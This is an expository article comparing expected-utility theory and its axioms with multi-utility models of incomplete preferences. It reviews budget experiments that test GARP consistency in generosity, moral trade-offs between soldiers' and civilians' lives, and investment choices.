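# How people and animals resolve conflicting values, compared with utility-maximising models

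## What a single utility function requires of an agent with several values

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics and decision theory. In this theory, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. Economists have since used it to predict what people do, and philosophers have used it to argue about what people should do.

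People and animals usually want several things at once. Someone looking for work may want both money and free evenings, and a foraging bird wants food but also wants to avoid predators. When these wants conflict, the agent may hesitate, postpone the choice, choose differently from one day to the next, or refuse to trade one against the other at all. An agent with a utility function doesn't need to do any of this, because the function already ranks the options. How well this describes real agents is mostly an empirical question, and psychologists, economists, biologists and neuroscientists have all run experiments on it. Interpreting those experiments requires a fairly exact idea of what an agent must be like for a utility function to describe it.

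For example, a person might be choosing between three jobs that differ only in pay and free time. Job A pays 60 thousand a year and leaves 20 free hours a week. Job A+ pays 62 thousand and is otherwise the same as Job A. Job B pays 45 thousand and leaves 35 free hours.

### Preferences and the four axioms

The theory starts from a preference relation, written A ≽ B when an agent ranks option A at least as high as option B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* derives the other relations from this one. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. The remaining case, in which neither holds, is important.

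Options include lotteries as well as sure things. The lottery {A, p; B, 1−p} gives A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that rests on four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Our job-seeker must prefer one offer or be indifferent between them, and cannot leave them unranked.

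A single utility function requires transitive preferences: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent with several values can break this rule quite easily by letting a different value decide each comparison. The *Preferences* entry retells Schumm's example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because box 1's red ball is prettier and the other balls match. It prefers box 2 to box 3 for the green ball and box 3 to box 1 for the blue, which completes a cycle. The example depends on the agent missing small differences, since box 3's red ball has to look as good as both box 1's and box 2's, although box 1's looks better than box 2's. Such imprecise perception is common. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, though anyone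 can tell the first cup from the last.

Continuity requires that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which M ∼ {L, p; N, 1−p}. People who put one value absolutely first violate this condition, so they have no utility function of the kind the theorem delivers, however decisive they are. Suppose someone judges jobs by average free time and looks at average pay only to break ties. She ranks B over A+ and A+ over A, without hesitation or cycles. If she must choose between A+ and a lottery between B and A, any chance of B, even one in a million, raises the lottery's average free time above the 20 hours that A and A+ both offer, so she takes the lottery. With no chance of B, the lottery is just A, and she takes A+. There is no probability at which she is indifferent between the lottery and A+.

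The independence axiom requires that, for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M exactly when {L, p; N, 1−p} ≽ {M, p; N, 1−p}. If the job-seeker prefers A+ to A, she must also prefer a 30% chance of A+ to a 30% chance of A when the alternative in both cases is unemployment. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) that few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar obey anything like independence. The axiom has more appeal for lotteries because only one outcome happens, whereas ingredients in a cup affect one another.

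### How the numbers come out of lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The proof shows how to build u, and the same method works for the jobs. Two more jobs serve as anchors. Top, a dream job with pay of 70 and 50 free hours, is assigned a utility of 1, and Bottom, a miserable job with pay of 30 and 10 free hours, is assigned 0. The utility of any job in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that job for certain and holding the lottery {Top, p; Bottom, 1−p}. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. For example, A and B might each have a utility of 0.5, and A+ a utility of 0.525.

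Now consider a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. By independence the person can swap A+ for its matching Top-or-Bottom lottery without any loss or gain, and can do the same with B. What she then holds boils down to a chance of Top of 0.6 × 0.525 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.515, with Bottom otherwise. Every lottery over the jobs reduces to a chance of Top in this way, and the bigger chance wins. That chance is the expected utility. (The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists the boiling-down step as an axiom of its own, Reduction.)

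The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 80 and adding 40 gives scores of 80 for A, 80 for B, 82 for A+, 40 for Bottom and 120 for Top, and leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged. Any other positive multiplier and added constant would also preserve the rankings, but no other kind of change would. The *Normative Theories* entry compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Calling A "twice as good" as Bottom is therefore meaningless, because it is true on the new scale but undefined on the old one, where Bottom scores 0. Comparisons of differences still hold, so the step from Bottom to A is as large as the step from A to Top on both scales.

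Adding pay and free time also gives the rescaled numbers. With u = pay + time, an hour of free time is worth one unit of pay, however much of each the person already has. Other utility functions let this rate vary, so someone might give up more pay for her tenth free hour than for her fortieth. But if both goods come in fine enough amounts and utility varies smoothly with them, there is some pay cut from job A that exactly offsets one more free hour. In this sense, the model settles conflicts between values beforehand. The agent has already fixed what money and time are worth in terms of each other, so when one job offers more money and the other more time, she only has to calculate which has the higher utility. Decision analysts who advise on problems with several criteria usually assume the same structure. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017)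 describes a gardener who compares vegetables by taste, number of meals and price, and the typical approach assigns each vegetable one overall value.

### Indifference and incompleteness

The table gives the jobs' scores under the single function and under two others that weight pay and time differently.

| Job | Pay | Free time | pay + time | 2·pay + time | pay + 2·time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
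| A | 60 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 100 |
| A+ | 62 | 20 | 82 | 144 | 102 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 80 | 125 | 115 |

If utility is pay + time, A and B tie, so the person must prefer A+ to B. This follows from completeness and transitivity, because she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B. Any improvement to one of two tied options, however small, breaks the tie.

Many people who can't decide between two jobs would still be undecided if one of them paid slightly more. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a much grimmer example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Your mother is in the path of a flood and your father is in the path of an avalanche. You can save only one, and you have no preference about which. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to the relatives of flood victims but not to the relatives of avalanche victims. Saving your father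 and getting counselling is better than saving him without it. If the two rescues had been tied, the counselling would now oblige you to save your father, and hardly anyone would accept that. In their everyday example, someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic need not choose bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

Under the small-improvement test, an agent's preferences are incomplete if she prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A but ranks neither against B. If A and B were tied, she would prefer A+ to B.

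The test is good, but it can give the wrong result. The agent prefers A+ to A, so the improvement isn't too small for her to notice, as the grain of sugar was. A better objection is that unlike things are harder to compare than like things. She could easily notice a raise between two versions of one job but miss the difference it makes when the other job differs in everything. The philosophers whom the *Normative Theories* entry calls epistemicists go further and hold that one of the three ordinary relations always applies, even when nobody can find out which.

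### Several utility functions at once

Doubts about completeness are as old as the theorem. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves calling it "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate. The game theorist Robert Aumann found completeness, alone among the axioms, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory that does without it. An agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function in a one-way sense: whenever she prefers A to B, A gets the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility need not mean that she has a preference. (The details needed repair. Aumann (1964), in a correction also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one of the theorems as first stated and gave conditions under which it holds.)

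One-way representation loses information. Suppose the job-seeker prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank either against B. The function pay + time is consistent with her preference because it scores A+ above A. But it also scores A+ at 82 and B at 80, and we can't tell from those scores that she has no preference between the two.

The multi-utility model keeps the information by keeping a whole set of functions. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, state it compactly for a finite list of outcomes and credit it to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's paper of 2004. The agent has a set U of utility functions, and

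L ≽ M if and only if the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every u in U.

When the set U contains only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. When two functions in U rank lotteries L and M in opposite ways, the agent leaves them unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers a natural interpretation, in which an incomplete preference consists of the comparisons that a family of complete rankings agree on.

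Suppose U contains two functions, 2·pay + time and pay + 2·time. A+ scores higher than A under both, 144 to 140 and 102 to 100, so the person prefers A+ to A. A scores higher than B under the first function, 140 to 125, but lower under the second, 100 to 115, so she doesn't rank A and B. Replacing A with A+ changes the scores slightly, but each function still favours the same job as before. With free time fixed at 20 hours, a job has to pay 75 before she prefers it to B, and its pay has to fall to 52.5 before she prefers B. Between those figures she doesn't rank the two. A big enough raise therefore settles the choice, which seems right, since people who can't choose between two careers usually could if the salary for one were high enough.

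For a finite list of jobs, the other axioms are enough to produce such a set. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the usual continuity condition is not always enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. One can also drop axioms other than completeness and still get a representation. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) start from independence alone, which already yields a loose kind of expected-utility representation, and show how it becomes more specific as they add back continuity, completeness and transitivity.

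The set U describes preferences but does not by itself determine a choice, and theorists disagree about which rule to add. Aumann suggested allowing any maximal option, where an option is maximal if the agent prefers no other option to it. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that score highest under at least one function in the set. The two rules differ if we add job C, with pay of 50 and 26 free hours, which scores 126 under the first function and 102 under the second. Neither A nor B beats C under both functions, so C is maximal. But A scores highest under the first function and B under the second, so E-admissibility rules C out.

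Under either rule, a person's choices can form a cycle even though her preferences do not. She may choose A over B and B over A+, but she chooses A+ over A. An observer who reads each choice as a strict preference therefore records A ≻ B, B ≻ A+ and A+ ≻ A. Bales and colleagues note that the same pattern can expose her to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off by her own ranking.

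Incomplete preferences can also produce odd results with lotteries. Suppose job X pays 70 with 20 free hours, job Y pays 30 with 60, and the person cannot rank either against B. A coin toss between X and Y has expected scores of 140 and 130, compared with B's 125 and 115, so she prefers the toss to B even though she knows it will give her a job she cannot rank against B. This never happens with complete preferences. It violates the principle of Negative Dominance, which says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second (*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) develops a related puzzle about agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several dimensions, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness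 after all. At the least, dropping completeness changes what the other axioms imply and makes independence in particular less obviously acceptable.

### Conflict, ignorance and change

A person may say "I can't decide between A and B" for different reasons. She may have a value conflict, meaning that she has thought it through and accepts two different ways of weighing pay against time. She may have a definite weighing but not yet know what it is, perhaps because she has never lived with 35 free hours a week. Or her weighing may change from one month to the next.

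The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguishes tentative incompleteness, where the agent has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more thought or information, from assertive incompleteness, where the agent maintains that the pair has no ranking. The *Preferences* entry divides the first kind in two. Some gaps can be resolved in only one way, because the agent already has a complete ranking that reflection would uncover. Others can be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Its examples of gaps that resist any resolution are comparisons between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances, and between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

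Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Job offers, for example, may expire before someone can fully compare them. So a person's choice does not show that she had ranked the options.

Not knowing one's own preferences differs from having conflicting values, because an agent who treats this ignorance like any other uncertainty still has complete preferences. Suppose she gives a 50% probability to 2·pay + time being her true utility function and 50% to pay + 2·time. A and B then both average 120. The raise in A+ brings its average to 123, so she prefers it to B. If she instead gives the pay-heavy function a 60% probability, A beats B by 124 to 121 even without the raise.

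The average depends on the scale of each function, which is arbitrary. Multiplying the pay-heavy function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but makes it dominate the average. To average the two functions, the agent needs a common scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not provide one. She could set Top to 1 and Bottom to 0 under both, but that assumes the difference between the best and worst jobs matters equally on either weighing, which is close to what she was unsure about. If she finds no good reason to choose a particular scale, she still has a set of functions instead of a single one.

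Changing preferences are harder to distinguish from conflict by observing choices. Suppose she gives more weight to pay on Monday and to time on Tuesday. She chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, and does the same with A+ in place of A. Her preferences are complete on each day, but her choices over the week could also have come from an agent with incomplete preferences. Cailloux and Destercke's definition doesn't separate the two cases, because it counts an attraction as a preference only if it persists over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes of context. By that definition, a fickle agent has incomplete preferences. They concede that fluctuation alone is weak evidence of incompleteness, because one can always model it as a complete preference plus occasional error, and they put more weight on choices that shift systematically with how the options are presented.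 Their definition is testable, but it hides the difference between an agent whose preference changes and one who has no preference between the options. Researchers who want to allow for fluctuation can test rules about frequencies instead of single choices, such as weak stochastic transitivity (if A is chosen over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then A is chosen over C at least half the time).

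### What the theorem is a theorem about

The theorem is a mathematical result connecting axioms to a utility function, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments do bear on the claims people base on it, some of which are stronger than others.

The axioms can be read normatively, as conditions a rational agent ought to satisfy, or descriptively, as conditions actual agents more or less do satisfy. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter who models a firm's past hiring and discovers a bias against some social group. A good descriptive model reproduces the bias, but the recruiter wants a normative model in order to depart from the firm's past decisions.

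The "as if" reading is a cautious form of the descriptive one. On this reading, the agent makes the choices that a maximiser of u would make, whatever goes on in its head. A bird could do this without calculating anything. *Normative Theories* calls decision theorists who take this view formalists. They treat utility as a convenient summary of preferences, while psychological realists hold that it corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire. Brain recordings would therefore matter a great deal to a realist but might not change a formalist's view.

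The readings differ over completeness in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgments an agent has, and does not oblige her to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she could fill in the gaps without breaking the other requirements. The job-seeker with two functions meets this requirement, since she could adopt either function, or their sum. Someone who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not, because no added preferences would remove the cycle. Bales and colleagues argue more bluntly that there are infinitely many possible outcomes, human beings can perform only finitely many computations, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This seems decisive against demanding an explicit ranking of everything, but it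 has less force against demanding a ranking of the two job offers.

Whether agents' preferences are in fact complete and consistent depends largely on what counts as a preference. According to the *Decision Theory* entry, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains choice. Economists often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from what an agent chose when other options were available. If an experimenter makes people choose, every pair of options yields a choice, so completeness is satisfied almost automatically. The remaining test is whether the choices are consistent with each other, which depends on which outcomes one counts as the same.

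### How finely to describe an outcome

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the outcomes are just A, B and C, no utility function fits these choices. But a defender of utility maximisation can include the option turned down in the description of each outcome, so that the first choice is between "A, having turned down B" and "B, having turned down A". The three choices then involve six outcomes, each of which occurs in only one comparison. If each chosen outcome has a utility of 1 and each rejected outcome a utility of 0, the person has maximised utility every time.

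The problem with including the rejected option in the description of an outcome is that it lets a utility function fit any pattern of choices. The resulting function doesn't constrain the agent's next choice, because that choice will involve new outcomes. Completeness also now requires the agent to rank A-having-turned-down-B against A-having-turned-down-C, a pair that no experimenter can offer anyone.

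Some fine-grained description of outcomes is plainly legitimate, though, so one cannot simply forbid it. The *Normative Theories* entry reports that most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to her. Sen argues that the process of choosing can matter, including who chooses. A person might want job B if she picks it herself but resent the same job if her employer assigns it to her. An observer who recorded both outcomes simply as "B" would be wrong to call her inconsistent.

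In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) model choice almost entirely from the agent's point of view. The agent chooses between described actions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and the possible states of the world and the outcomes are both part of her own picture of the problem. They apply the theory to an experiment on lung cancer treatment, in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when told how many patients in a hundred survived, and 44% did when told how many died. The theory doesn't require an agent to recognise "90 live" and "10 die" as the same fact, so her preferences can differ between the two versions and still satisfy the axioms. Blume and colleagues consider this a strength, because they think the problem lies in how people understand the description. They can also model a more sophisticated agent who knows the two descriptions are equivalent.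 But letting the agent's descriptions vary makes expected utility harder to test, because preferences that are usually considered inconsistent can still satisfy it.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit: two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz objects with the case of an agent who irrationally prefers x to y, chooses x and would pay for it. Broome's rule gives x and y the same utility, so under that rule she violates expected utility theory by paying for x. Schwarz argues that she is doing exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that her preference is at fault. For empirical purposes, Schwarz's position is stronger. Whether an animal or a person maximises something is a question about that agent, and Broome's rule makes the answer depend partly on what the observer considers reasonable. However, removing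 every limit brings back the six outcomes and the utility function that fits any choices.

An experimenter can test the utility model without settling the philosophical questions, provided she fixes her description of outcomes before collecting data. She names the features that define an outcome, such as pay and free hours, and uses the same features for every choice she compares. She holds constant anything else that might plausibly matter, such as who is choosing, what they know, how hungry the animal is and how much time has passed. She also collects enough overlapping choices that the same outcome is compared with several alternatives, because otherwise no pattern of choices could contradict the model. Budget experiments do this by treating outcomes as quantities of goods, and the choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) exactly when some increasing utility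 function fits them. If the choices violate GARP, a defender of the utility model may still propose that the subjects also cared about variety, or about looking greedy. That reply is fair as long as the new feature is added to the list before the next experiment, so that the revised model can also fail.

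## Experiments in which people divide a budget between two values

The best evidence for the utility model comes from experiments in which people divide a fixed budget between two things they value. The experimenter changes the prices from round to round, so that giving a stranger a dollar might cost three dollars in one round and a third of a dollar in the next. Someone who chooses haphazardly will eventually contradict herself. Most people in these experiments contradict themselves rarely or only slightly, even when the choice is between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives.

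### GARP, Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars to spend on two goods, and write (2, 4) for two units of the first good and four of the second. On Monday the first good costs 1 dollar and the second costs 2, and she buys (2, 4) for 10 dollars. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2), again for 10. On Monday (4, 2) would have cost only 8 dollars, leaving 2 to spend on more of either good. If more is better, her Monday purchase therefore reveals that she strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2). Her Tuesday purchase reveals the opposite, because (2, 4) would have cost only 8 dollars that day. No increasing utility function fits both purchases.

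GARP extends this test to chains of choices. A bundle A is directly revealed preferred to B if the agent chose A when she could have afforded B. It is indirectly revealed preferred to Z if she chose A over B, B over C, and so on down to Z. GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, she never chose B when buying A would have left her with money to spare.

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967: if a finite list of budget choices satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function fits all of them. The proof builds such a function out of the prices. Suppose the shopper had instead bought (4, 3) on Monday and (3, 4) on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost 11 on the other day, so she could not have afforded it and GARP holds. Now value any bundle (a, b) at both days'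 prices and take the smaller figure:

U(a, b) = min(a + 2b, 2a + b).

On Monday, everything she can afford is worth at most 10 at that day's prices, so no affordable option scores above 10, and (4, 3) scores exactly 10. The same reasoning applies to (3, 4) on Tuesday. With more choices, the construction has to rescale and shift each day's prices first, and suitable numbers for doing so exist if her choices satisfy GARP. Many other functions would fit the same purchases.

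Since people make slips, economists usually also measure how badly choices violate GARP. Afriat's efficiency index does this by multiplying every budget by the same fraction when working out what the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction that removes the contradictions. In the first example it is 0.8, because when each budget shrinks from 10 to 8, the rejected bundle costs the whole budget and leaves nothing over. The shopper could have bought (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday, ended up with the same goods, and kept 4 of her 20 dollars. The index depends on the worst contradiction and not on how many there are, so a single careless click can lower it a lot.

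A good score also means little unless careless choices would have produced a bad one. If the budget lines never cross, for example, no two choices can conflict. Experimenters therefore simulate people who choose at random from the same budgets and count how many violate GARP.

### Sharing money with a stranger

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used this test to check whether generosity is consistent with utility maximisation. Their 176 subjects, all volunteers from economics courses, divided tokens between themselves and another, anonymous subject. In one decision, a subject had 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two points if she passed it on. Most subjects made eight such decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision at ten cents a point.

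Only 18 of the 176 subjects violated any of the revealed preference axioms that Andreoni and Miller checked, and for 14 of those an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed every GARP violation. Three subjects had an efficiency index below 0.95. Among simulated random choosers, 78% violated GARP with eight budgets and 95% with eleven. Andreoni and Miller also built artificial subjects by drawing each answer from a different real person, and 76% to 86% of these had violations. So each real person was consistent in her own way, not just because everyone gave roughly similar, sensible-looking answers.

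Subjects also passed on more of their tokens when giving cost less, from an average of 20% when a dollar for the stranger cost them three dollars to 32% when it cost them a third of a dollar.

Many subjects followed simple rules. Forty kept all the tokens, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave all the tokens to whichever person would get more points for them, though some of those 11 did otherwise when the points were equal. Each rule corresponds to a standard utility function: one's own payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs, and the sum of the two payoffs, respectively. Together, these functions exactly account for the choices of 43% of the subjects.

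The test assumes that more money for either person is never worse, but this wasn't true for some subjects. In the last session the experimenters fixed how many points each person had and let the subject choose what a point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. A subject with 10 points, paired with someone who had 130, could take $1 and let the other person have $13, or lower the value of a point so that both got less. Andreoni and Miller found that 23% of subjects had preferences under which such a sacrifice can be worthwhile. A utility function can still describe these people, but it has to include a dislike of getting less than the other person.

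### Trading soldiers' lives against civilians'

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, gave 1,745 American adults a much harder conflict of values than how to share a few dollars. In the scenario, country A is certain to win its war against country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die and almost no civilians. If it bombs B's civilians until B surrenders, 4 million civilians will die and almost no soldiers. It can also combine the two, sparing about three soldiers for every two civilians it kills. B's rulers started the war against their people's wishes, and both armies consist of conscripts.

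Subjects picked the outcome that felt morally right to them. They did this for 21 scenarios, in which the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million and the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. The options came in round millions, and six scenarios offered only the two extremes. Each subject then went through all 21 again with a different account of who had consented to the war. For some the civilians now supported it, and for others the soldiers had volunteered. (Half the subjects did the two versions in the opposite order.)

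The usual moral dilemmas in psychology can't show whether people would compromise, because they offer only two options, such as pushing a bystander in front of a runaway trolley or letting it kill five workers. When compromise was possible, 71% of subjects chose it at least once. These choices seem deliberate, because in each version of the war, 85% of the people who compromised did so three or more times, and they chose an intermediate option in 58% of the scenarios that offered one.

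The compromises also followed the exchange rate. The more soldiers each civilian death would save, the larger the share of soldiers that subjects wanted to save. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers, which they call a "rightness function" because it ranks outcomes by how right they feel. It has a weight α for civilians and a second parameter for how strongly judgments respond to the exchange rate. The second parameter came out close to 2, and at exactly 2 the function simplifies to

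v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved. In the original version of the war α was 0.61. With 6 million soldiers at risk and 1.5 saved per civilian killed, the function is highest when country A spares about 2.0 million civilians and saves about 2.9 million soldiers. If each civilian death saved three soldiers, the best outcome would save about 3.9 million of the 6 million. The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war.

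A curve through the averages could hide a lot of inconsistent choices by individuals, so the individual GARP results matter more. The table covers the original version of the war. A subject could commit up to 152 violations.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Subjects who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random choice | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
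| Simulated: each answer drawn from a different subject | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent chooser with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: consistent extreme chooser with random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

The figure for all subjects is inflated, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time automatically satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The subjects who compromised had many chances to contradict themselves but mostly didn't. They were more consistent than simulated choosers who made one mistake and were otherwise perfectly consistent.

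Each subject earned one dollar for making judgments about an imaginary war, and people might well decide differently if they had to give a real order. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot weigh one moral value against another.

### The dispute over Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is close to that idea. In this theory, the thought of killing an innocent person triggers an emotional alarm against doing it, while a separate, slower process of reasoning counts the lives at stake. Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested in 2012 that the emotional prohibition is non-negotiable, which would explain why such dilemmas feel impossible to resolve, and they called for experiments to test this. Guzmán and colleagues argue that their experiment refutes the suggestion, because someone under an absolute prohibition on killing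 civilians would not choose to kill 2 million of them to save 3 million soldiers. Their argument seems right for the majority who compromised.

Greene (2023) replied in a letter to the same journal that his theory allows for compromise. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he argued that the theory lets judgments respond to the stakes, and he cited earlier work on how people integrate an emotional aversion with a count of lives. Cosmides and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original study, answered that this doesn't explain the main finding. If a theory specifies only that feelings and calculations are "integrated", it doesn't predict how many civilians a person will think it right to sacrifice or explain why that person's compromises should satisfy GARP.

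In the original study, Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning could not have kept the answers consistent, because people would have had to check each new answer against as many as 435 earlier comparisons. They conclude that an unconscious process computes the best available outcome each time, and add that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

That claim is too strong. Someone could always pick the midpoint between the two extremes, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. Apart from the rounding to whole millions, she would never violate GARP, because the midpoint of every such budget line maximises the product c × s. She wouldn't need to remember her earlier answers or multiply anything.

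The midpoint rule doesn't fit the average subject, who saved a larger share of soldiers as the exchange rate improved. But with two goods, many other rules would. Suppose a person bases the share of soldiers she saves only on the exchange rate, and never lowers that share when the rate improves. Her choices satisfy GARP, again apart from rounding, whatever the exact shares are. The average answers fit this pattern, because for a given exchange rate subjects saved about the same share of soldiers however many were at risk. Someone could follow such a rule consciously, or her alarm and her arithmetic could jointly produce it. The artificial subjects with a median of 45 violations aren't evidence against this, because each combined answers from many people and so followed no single rule.

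The GARP results therefore support the claim that most people traded off lives in a stable and orderly way, but they don't show what process produced those choices. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene has since written that the dual-process theory "gets much right, but needs revision", and he cites studies of brain lesions as evidence that separate processes produce the conflicting responses. Those processes could still feed into one rule that produces consistent choices.

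A similar doubt applies to the claim that people build a new rightness function for each situation. Guzmán and colleagues infer this because 78% of subjects changed their judgments when the account of who had consented changed, and most of those subjects remained consistent within each version. A single lasting function would give the same answers if it valued a volunteer's life differently from a conscript's. The choice between these explanations depends on whether the description of an outcome includes who had consented.

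### Dividing money between risky accounts

Investing involves a conflict between safety and average return. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) studied this conflict with 1,182 participants in a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a red account and a blue account along a randomly selected budget line. Only one account would pay out, and both were equally likely to be chosen. Putting equal amounts in both accounts removed all risk, while putting everything in the cheaper account gave the highest average payoff.

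Participants' consistency varied widely. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report higher consistency among people with more income or education, men, and younger people. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after accounting for current income, education and family structure. This figure barely changed when the researchers also accounted for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

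This suggests that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory, but it is less clear what. Better decisions may have made people richer, or managing more money may have given them practice. Someone who reads a budget graph carefully may also read a mortgage contract carefully, without having better-ordered values than other people.

Choices can also be highly consistent with GARP and still be far from maximising expected utility. Suppose the shopper's two goods are now two accounts, only one of which will pay out, with equal probability. On Monday she pays 10 for (2, 4), although she could have paid 8 for (4, 2), which offers the same even chance of receiving 2 or 4. This purchase alone violates expected utility theory, because the two bundles have the same expected utility and (4, 2) would have left her with money to spend. It violates GARP only in combination with her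 Tuesday purchase, because GARP allows her to prefer one account for its own sake.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested both requirements on 154 people who had each divided money among three accounts 50 times. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions. Only 20 people (13%) made choices that were perfectly consistent with any increasing utility function, and nobody's choices were perfectly consistent with expected utility. A much smaller share of people were consistent than in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, but 50 choices among three accounts give people far more opportunities to be inconsistent than eight choices between two.

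Most people narrowly missed the first requirement. The median efficiency index was about 0.96, so inconsistency wasted at most about 4% of the median subject's budget. One can calculate a similar index for expected utility by shrinking the budgets until an expected-utility function fits. On this index, 54% of subjects came fairly close to expected utility, scoring above 0.85, but only 29% scored above 0.9 and 14% above 0.95. Scores looked similar in a companion experiment in which 168 people knew all the probabilities.

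Some of the shortfall came from people who made trade-offs in an orderly way that was inconsistent with expected utility. One subject nearly always put equal amounts into the two accounts with unknown chances, so it made no difference which of them paid. Her choices scored 0.94 against utility functions in general but only 0.66 against expected utility. Dembo and colleagues tried two looser models, one that allows for this kind of caution about unknown odds and another that keeps fixed probabilities but drops the expected-utility formula. When they used whichever model fitted each person better, the share of subjects scoring above 0.9 rose from 29% to 50%.

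### Undecided people in a forced choice

The third account also provides some evidence about why people contradict themselves. With only two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP includes two choices that conflict directly, as the shopper's do. So an experiment with two goods can't detect someone whose choices conflict only in cycles of three or more. An experiment with three goods can, but Dembo and colleagues found that everyone who violated GARP had at least one direct conflict. Only 25 of the 154 also had a longer cycle that didn't contain a direct conflict.

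Dembo and colleagues interpret the direct conflicts as a sign of incomplete preferences. Suppose the shopper fits the multi-utility model with two functions, a^0.2 × b^0.8 and a^0.8 × b^0.2. Given each day's budget, her Monday purchase maximises the first function and her Tuesday purchase maximises the second. She doesn't rank the two bundles, so neither purchase goes against her preferences. But a shopper whose tastes changed overnight, or who misread Tuesday's prices, could make the same purchases. The conflicts rule out a complete, unchanging preference carried out without error, but they don't show which of those three conditions failed.

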